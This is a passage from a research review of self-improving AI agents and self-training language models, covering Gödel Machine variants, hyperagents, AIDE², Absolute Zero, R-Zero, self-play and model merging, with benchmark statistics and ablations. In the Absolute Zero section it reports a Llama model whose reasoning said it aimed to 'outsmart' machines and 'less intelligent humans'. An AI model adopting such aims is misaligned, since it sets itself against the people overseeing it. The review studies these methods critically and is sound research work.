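| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

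The bottom row is weaker evidence for the archive than it appears, because this version also removes selection for higher scores. Each working child replaces its parent, even if it is worse. Always editing the best agent, as Robeyns and colleagues did, is a fairer comparison. On SWE-bench, that version gained about 20 points over the starting agent, and the full system gained 10 more. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on editing weaker agents.

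Even the 10 points are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the reduced versions vary as little, their lower Polyglot scores are unlikely to be due to chance, but there is no such estimate of variation for SWE-bench. The full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, at $22,000 against about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the starting agent makes every edit. This may be partly because more of its agents could still edit code (51.3%, against 32.5% for each of the other two), and only working agents go on to the longer tests.

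Small test sets add to the uncertainty. For an agent that solves half of its tasks, the standard error of the score is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 tasks (√(0.5 × 0.5/60)) and 3.5 points with 200. Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces this error, because easy tasks raise both scores, but randomness in the model's answers remains.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the public logs of six runs to estimate the effects of individual edits. In the full SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. Edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Noise from testing each agent only once might account for a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which would leave √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4, for real differences between edits.

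Rong He then simulated the search with edits that make no difference on average but vary by this amount, so that some truly help and others truly hurt:

| Version | Actual best score | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selecting the better results of edits that only sometimes help is therefore enough to explain the rise in scores. The simulation takes its settings from the same runs, so it cannot rule out other explanations. The selected edits in the simulation have real effects, unlike the 99 useless variants, whose gains were all noise. This fits the successful transfer from SWE-bench.

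The ranges for the full system and the version with a fixed editor mostly overlap, so another pair of runs could easily have reversed their order. The failure of the version without an archive is a much more reliable result, but it mainly shows that some form of selection is necessary.

### Does the failure log help?

If o1's diagnosis guides the edit, the new agent should be more likely to solve the task in the log than other tasks its parent failed. Rong He could test this because the software had picked the task at random. In 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. This difference is the opposite of the predicted one, and it could be due to chance.

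A possible reason appears in the logs from early in the SWE-bench run, where o1 proposed the same change, letting the agent edit a range of lines, after three different failures in two repositories. Its instructions ask for general improvements, and it may well have proposed this one after reading almost any failure. A general edit can still be valuable, so the result does not mean that the diagnosis was useless. Edits based on the designers' goals gained an average of 0.34 points, about the same as the 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnosis.

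Failure feedback can also guide edits to a model's instructions. Rong He had small models rewrite their own instructions, showing each model either the failure it was meant to fix or another failure from the same category. Showing the target failure raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 7 points for Phi-4-mini, though the Phi-4-mini increase could have been chance. Fixing the target failure did not reliably improve scores on new questions.

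### Sharing experience between variants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive mainly as a supply of parents for new agents. In the original design, a useful tool that appears in one branch stays there unless another branch reinvents it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that stored agents can also help with diagnosis and with deciding what to test, and that an archive's size alone does not show what it contributes.

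*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches learn from each other. It picks two parents at a time, based on each agent's score multiplied by the square root of its novelty. An agent is novel if it solves different tasks from the four agents most similar to it. Each parent contributes a record of its past code changes and one failed attempt, including the log and test results. Each parent then uses both records to edit its own code and produces one child.

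Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced the same number of agents without sharing. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% without sharing, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. They identified nine tools that had driven the improvement. The group method's best agent had eight of them, while the best agent without sharing had five. The other four had appeared in separate branches of that search.

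A full run of either method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. To save money, Weng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of each SWE-bench run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% therefore reflects both a better harness and a better model. The comparison between the methods is fairer because both switched models at the same point.

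The size of the SWE-bench gap is less certain because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% is possible with 60 tasks (34 solved) but not with the full benchmark of 500, while 71.0% is possible with 500 tasks (355 solved) but not with 60. The fifth-best agents scored 58.3% with sharing and 45.0% without, which are both possible with 60 tasks and show a similar advantage for sharing.

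Weng and colleagues also manually added bugs to an agent's harness. The group method repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 without sharing. The faulty agent could consult the records of a related agent that worked, so the result mostly shows that a working example helps.

### Comparing failures

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Most earlier systems based each edit on one failed attempt. The new system can still do this, but it can also base an edit on a comparison between one agent's attempts at two tasks, or between attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages. When it compares two agents, the failing agent reads the other's log and adapts the approach to its own harness without copying any code. The logs come from earlier tests, so the comparison requires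 no extra tests.

Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which a task succeeds only if every ability it needs works. Suppose an agent fails one task that needs file search, editing and testing, and another that needs file search, testing and a build tool. If one defect caused both failures, it must be in file search or testing, which narrows down what the next edit should change. The argument depends on the failures having a common cause. In simulations where comparisons did not make a successful repair more likely, the new system did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

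In the real experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each was allowed 24 edits and 200 attempts at single tasks, an average of only eight attempts per agent. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%. That difference is three tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap was much wider on the Polyglot subset, where both started at 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%.

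The SWE-bench search took about 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the Polyglot search about 40. The older system took a similar amount of time for each.

The harness from the Polyglot search also raised scores on subsets of two other repository benchmarks, from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley-Gödel harness scored 13.3% and 43.3% on the same subsets. A harness from the SWE-bench search raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%, though the older system's harness also raised it to 70.0%.

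The ablations are harder to interpret. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between lineages. Both scores are close to the 77.9% of the older system, which makes neither comparison. Each kind of comparison therefore seems to add almost nothing alone, while the two together seem to add about 15 points. They may depend on each other, but an unusually lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the small subsets and limited number of runs leave the variation between runs uncertain.

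### Cheaper searches

Testing is the main expense in these searches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reduces this expense by using a model to judge new agents before the long tests. After a quick check on four tasks, the judge compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten leading agents, one at a time, and picks a winner each time. It is not shown the benchmark tasks or results. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot exercises costs $6.

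The system combines the judge's choices into a strength θ for each agent, such that agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability

θ*ᵢ*/(θ*ᵢ* + θ*ⱼ*).

An agent of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The system chooses parents based on their strength rank, their test score rank, and how often they have already been parents. It can continue the search from a promising agent while that agent's tests are still running.

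This search started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, again with o3-mini doing the exercises, and reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 edits. It took less than five hours and cost about $150. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the original system's 30.7%. Newer models may explain part of the advantage. GPT-5 mini made the edits because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, and the judge was the stronger GPT-5.4. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a judge that favors familiar edits could screen out the unusual branches that an archive is meant to preserve.

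At $150 per run, researchers could afford to repeat the archive ablations properly. Twenty runs would cost $3,000, less than a seventh of what the Darwin Gödel Machine's single run on SWE-bench cost.

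## Whether an agent's improvements make it better at improving

Agents that rewrite their own code rely on the assumption that an agent that writes better code also makes better changes to itself. If so, each improvement should help the agent find the next one. The assumption is plausible for coding agents, but not for agents in general. *Hyperagents* points out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

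Even for coding agents, the evidence is mixed. In the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, higher-scoring agents did not make more valuable edits. An agent that scored 10 points higher gained about 1.5 points less from its edit, though that difference could be due to chance. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

The agents became less likely to break themselves when editing their own code. In the first half of the run, 43% of attempted edits produced a working agent, and in the second half 55% did. When the starting agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code had changed too much for that agent to edit reliably. This kind of progress is limited because the share can't exceed 100%, which is about 2.3 times the initial 43%.

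### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption and found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. For every agent in a finished search, they correlated the score used to choose parents with the best score among that agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the simpler loop of Robeyns and colleagues. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively.

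Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It estimates the clade's productivity as the number of tests that its members have passed, divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has taken ten tests:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Clade total | Clade productivity |
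|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 4 and 3 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 57% |

A has the higher score but the worse descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would pick A as a parent 2.7 times as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passed), τ(1 + failed)),

where both counts cover the whole clade, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The numbers fall near the clade's pass rate and vary less when there are more tests. At the start τ is 1, and B's number beats A's about 85% of the time. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so halfway through the search it is 2, and B wins about 92% of the time. The search thus takes fewer chances as the budget runs out.

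The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. After *N* tests, it allows about *N*^0.6 agents, or 55 agents for 800 tests. It spends the remaining steps testing existing agents one task at a time. It mostly picks agents whose own scores are good, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using the budget.

Wang and colleagues gave each method 800 tests and the same starting agent:

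| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks, so it may be luck. The savings in computing time are much larger, but they come partly from running edits and tests in parallel, and CPU-hours do not include the cost of model calls.

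A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, up from 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the improved agent.

Clade productivity predicted the best descendant's score better than an agent's own score did. Its correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, with more heavily tested agents given more weight. This does not show that the favoured agents were better editors, because children inherit about two thirds of a difference in their parents' scores. A clade that scores well now will therefore tend to contain high scorers later, even if its members edit no better than others.

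Wang and colleagues also prove that a search given the true productivity of every clade could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. It does not guarantee the same result for a search that estimates productivity from a few tests.

### Rewriting the procedure that makes the changes

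Instead of hoping that better coding leads to better edits, researchers can make the editing procedure itself the thing to improve. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did this with a short program, the "improver", that asks a language model for several better versions of a solution and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code as the solution to work on:

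*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁).

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, and *û* is its score, the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. The language model stays the same throughout.

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples, some of which were wrongly labeled. Over three rounds, the average score on new examples rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other problems without further changes, and it beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. They caution that an improver that does better on such tasks may be no better at improving itself.

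*Hyperagents* extends the idea to whole agents. Each hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. In the main experiments, the base model and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed. On the Polyglot exercises, this system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The other domains show more clearly what an editable meta agent adds. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In another, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot. These are the median test scores over five runs:

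| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so the improvement from zero exaggerates the progress. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, but they didn't need that version's hand-written instructions for each domain.

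The experimenters measured the ability to improve by freezing a meta agent and letting it create up to 50 new task agents. They chose the best one on validation tasks and recorded its gain on test tasks. The tasks involved grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a domain the earlier runs had not touched. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, while hyperagents from the paper and robot runs achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Most of the gain therefore came from the editing procedure, which had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done.

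This is good evidence that an improved procedure can transfer, although part of the gain again came from fixing the answer format. It is weaker evidence that improvements compound, because the earlier experience gave the agents a head start but perhaps no lasting advantage. When the experimenters let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

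### Comparing an old improver with a new one

The test with only the meta agent is close to the swap test of Chen and colleagues. Four studies used a matched swap test to support a claim that the improver had become better at improving. Three reported that the later improver did better, and Chen and colleagues classed the results of the fourth, STOP, as mixed.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the successful tests, in which the original improver worked on one copy of a system and an updated version worked on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2. This is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of recursive improvement, but it comes from one system at one budget. Over five rounds, runs in which the improver was updated gained about 50% more per round than runs without updates, and they levelled off later and at a higher score.

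A single swap test also cannot show that gains accelerate. Showing that would take a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a growing margin.

### Constant, shrinking and growing returns

A simple recurrence shows why the margin matters. Let *g*ₜ be the gain in round *t*, and suppose that each gain is a fixed multiple of the last:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *g*ₜ.

If the first round adds 4 points on a scale with no upper limit, such as a contest rating, the total gain depends on *r* as follows:

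| *r* | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | no limit |
| 1.3 | 9.2 | 36.2 | 170.5 | no limit |

After two rounds the totals differ by 1.2 points, well within the noise of a 60-task benchmark. A short run that keeps improving is therefore consistent with all three futures.

*r* depends on how much better the improver gets and how much harder the next improvement is to find. The updated improver in *MetaRSI / RSI2* gained about 1.5 times as much as the original. If every round brought such an update, but each gain was twice as hard to find as the last, *r* would be about 0.7 and progress would level off. If each gain was only 1.2 times as hard to find, *r* would be about 1.2 and progress would accelerate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that research in general can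 speed up only if better methods, shared results and more workers outweigh the rising effort that each advance requires.

Faster rounds can make a plateau harder to notice. If each round gains 0.7 times as much as the last but takes half as long, progress per day rises by 40% each round, but the total never exceeds 13.3 points.

### Reasons to expect compounding or a plateau

The best argument for compounding is that some improvements, such as a better editing tool or a record of failed changes, help with almost any later change. The transfer between domains in *Hyperagents* supports this.

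A frozen base model limits how much an agent can improve itself. A harness can help the model use its abilities better, but the model's edits to the harness are only as good as its ideas, and the weaker models in STOP made their improvers worse. Changing the model as well could raise this limit. In another swap test that Chen and colleagues found, a newer generation of the model designed better workflows (plans for which agent does what) than the previous one.

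Testing is another obstacle, because small gains are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks. Measuring a five-point difference between them with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 800 independent attempts per agent. Measuring a one-point difference with the same relative precision takes 20,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tests cost roughly $6 per task, so that many attempts would cost almost $120,000 per agent. With fewer tests, the search will often keep changes that do nothing and discard some that help.

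Some researchers are trying to avoid this expense. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a way to score code edits before running them. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), agents make several changes to the same parent, inspect the code and combine the compatible changes without looking at task scores. This saves money, but someone still has to test the final agent to know whether it improved.

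Scores can also level off because they are close to the benchmark's maximum. The Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent scored less than seven points below the maximum on its Polyglot subset, so an apparent plateau there may only mean that harder tasks are needed.

The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It also finds that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The October audit by Chen and colleagues supports the doubt about reliability, since only 20 of the 90 studies evaluated two or more full runs of their loop on tests outside the loop.

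### What AI companies have measured

Companies that build AI have begun to measure how much it speeds up their own research. Weco AI, which makes research agents, tested this with AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent for machine-learning and programming research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gain did not come from spending more.

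The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence, because about four of 99 useless variants would be accepted by luck, and two further runs accepted only two and four. Better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the search. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

The eight days still depended on the two years, because the production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also had one of the new agents do the rewriting. It produced further accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was a better improver than the production agent, and more runs were too expensive.

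Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool Claude Code, and code output per person has grown eightfold, according to company figures cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This does not mean that research has also sped up eightfold. If programming took half of a project's time and became eight times faster while everything else stayed the same, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

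## Models that improve by competing, teaching and merging

Training the base model may improve an agent more than editing its harness, but training normally requires many tasks with reliable answers. Models can provide much of this training material for each other. One model can set exercises for another, play games against it or learn from a debate with it. A search algorithm can also combine the weights of existing models.

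### A model that writes its own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to write short programming tasks, as the proposer, and to attempt them, as the solver. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. In the last case, it sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.

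A training round goes like this:

1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes new ones that differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program. The system rejects any that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the remaining tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights for both roles at once.

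Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. The proposer's reward depends on *p*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if *p* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *p* otherwise, so the proposer gets no reward for impossible or trivial tasks. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

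The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model, on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it trained only on coding exercises. The best earlier model of this size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a version with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

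Learning to choose good exercises seems to have mattered less than practising on checked ones. In an ablation with a general 7-billion-parameter model, training only the solver gave a score of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for training both roles. That difference could be noise, since two of the nine benchmarks have only 30 questions each. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8.

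The training rewards correct answers but does not control the reasoning that leads to them. A Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

### Exercises without an answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter. It starts with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn on mathematics questions. The proposer first gets five training updates while the solver stays fixed, and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A question stays in the training set if three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then gets 15 updates that reward it for matching the labels,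 and the next round begins.

The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common one. The two systems therefore favour different tasks:

| *p* | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero targets a success rate of one half because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score higher than others. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.09 at *p* = 0.9.

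To discourage repetition, the system subtracts a penalty from the reward when questions in the same batch have similar wording. If 16 questions in a batch of 128 are near-copies of each other, each loses 16/128, or 0.125.

The weakness is that *p* measures agreement, not accuracy. If the solver answers "12" five times and gives five other answers, the question earns the full reward even if 12 is wrong. The solver then trains to answer 12 more often.

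Even so, the method worked for a few rounds. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to between 49.1 and 49.9, depending on the table in the paper. Training on human-labelled problems instead gave about 50.6. *R-Zero* also beat *Absolute Zero* on these benchmarks, by 49.9 to 46.4 with this model and 53.7 to 52.7 with a larger one, though *R-Zero* had trained on mathematics questions and *Absolute Zero* on code.

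### Why the gains stop

Huang and colleagues followed the 4-billion-parameter model for four rounds. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles:

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

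About 5.5 of the 6.5 points came in the first round. The two-model version improved slightly in the next two rounds and then dropped, while the one-model version declined from the second round on. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, also peaked after one round.

The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. The system also searches for questions to which the solver gives conflicting answers, and majority votes are least reliable on those questions. The measured rate of decline depends on which model judges the answers. The two-model figures in the table treat Gemini's answers as correct, whereas a check with GPT-4o found that 79%, 69% and 63% of labels were correct in the first three rounds.

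Bad labels cannot fully explain the decline, however, because the smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 48.8% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lose diversity by training only on their own output.

Two papers from 2026 support this suspicion. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* reports that the proposer's questions stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver's progress levels off. Standard measures of diversity miss this because they compare wording. *R-Diverse* describes two ways questions can look varied when they aren't. They can differ within a batch but return in later rounds, or they can test the same skill in new wording. R-Zero's penalty prevents neither, since it compares only the wording of questions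 in the same batch.

A filter that runs each task may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and filters on Python tasks and on tasks in a tiny artificial language. Without the filter, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward. It collapsed sooner when only the proposer had access to true answers and the solver still learned from agreement among its own answers, so partial access to the truth can be worse than none.

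Some tasks have no interpreter but have other sources of evidence. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver for search agents without human-written questions or answers. Both can use a search engine, so the questions are based on documents outside the model.

### Playing against a copy

A game needs no answer key because its rules determine who has won. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. Because the model played against itself, its opponent improved as it did. The games were zero-sum, so one side's gain was the other side's loss. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the result of the game was the only reward.

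Using one model for both sides can make training unstable, because every game pushes the same weights towards two opposite goals. The system therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from each new result to get the reward. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and the first player averages +0.3, then a win as first player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

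With the correction, 400 training steps also improved results outside the games. These are averages over eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science:

| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

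Poker alone brought the first model to 43.4, so the other two games added little. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's reasoning and look for habits that might explain the transfer. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems require it. These figures show that similar reasoning appears in both games and mathematics, but not that the games caused it.

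Training against a changing opponent helped more than training against a fixed one. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the model trained by self-play. It had probably learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The self-play model won 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. That win rate alone doesn't show progress, since a model that had stopped learning would also win about half.

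### Programs that must beat all their ancestors

If strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, a model can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits the programs. Its weights stay fixed, so only the programs evolve.

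The search starts with one program. Each round, it evolves a new program to do as well as possible against all the earlier winners at once. The score rewards both surviving and eliminating opponents. In a battle between two programs, two points are awarded at a steady rate and split equally between the programs still running. A program that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second, or 1.5 in total.

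Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but each beat or tied only 27.9% on average because it had specialised in one opponent. In longer runs, the programs gradually did better against human programs not used in the search, and one beat or tied about 85% of them.

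Keeping old opponents also reduced the circling. When each new program had to compete against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%.

Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the winners came to behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Some of this convergence may be useful, since a good general strategy should work from any starting point. But the convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could see it only when they combined many runs. Within each round, they kept a grid of niches, and results were worse without it.

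### Learning from a debate

A group of models can also teach each other without competing. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, began with identical copies of a model and trained each copy on its own part in a debate:

1. Three copies, the generators, answer a question separately.
2. Three more copies, the critics, read summaries of the others' answers and give new ones.
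3. The majority answer at the end of the debate becomes the label.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that matched the label.
5. Each critic trains on debates in which it ended with that answer. Some of these start with a wrong answer, so the critic learns to correct mistakes as well as to keep correct answers.

The training used 500 questions per dataset and no human answers. On easier problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the results were:

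| Model | Alone | Debate, no training | One round of training | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 66.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 22.5% | 28.2% |

For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the group's answers and used copies of it in the same kind of debate. With Phi-3, these copies reached 56.8% after one round, and the two-point difference from separate training is within the margin of error. The advantage of separate training appeared in later rounds, when the single model's performance fell while the group kept improving.

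Subramaniam and colleagues offer diversity as the explanation. The single model's answers became more alike with every round, so its copies had less to correct in each other. In the group, each model assigned less and less probability to the other models' answers, while accuracy rose. This is a correlation over a few rounds and two models, but it fits the explanation.

Like R-Zero, this method trains on majority votes, yet it lasted for five rounds. One possible reason is that people wrote the questions, so the questions did not get harder during training. The method requires training and running six models, which took four large GPUs.

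### Merging existing models

Merging creates a new model from the weights of old ones, without further training. It works best when the models have a common ancestor. For each model *k*, one subtracts the ancestor's weights to get the change that training made, τ*ₖ*. The merged weights are then

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ*ₖ*τ*ₖ*,

where λ*ₖ* sets how much of each change to include. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in a Japanese model and 0.47 in a mathematics model. With λ at 0.8 for the Japanese model and 0.6 for the mathematics model, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.53. Here the two models pull in opposite directions, and such conflicts can damage both skills. Some merging methods therefore drop small changes and those that go against the majority.

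People used to choose these settings largely by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm instead. To make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B. The algorithm adjusted only two numbers per model: how strongly to apply its changes from Mistral 7B, and what share of those changes to keep. It tried 1,000 combinations and scored each on 1,069 questions. The test used 250 other questions, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

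| Model or method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
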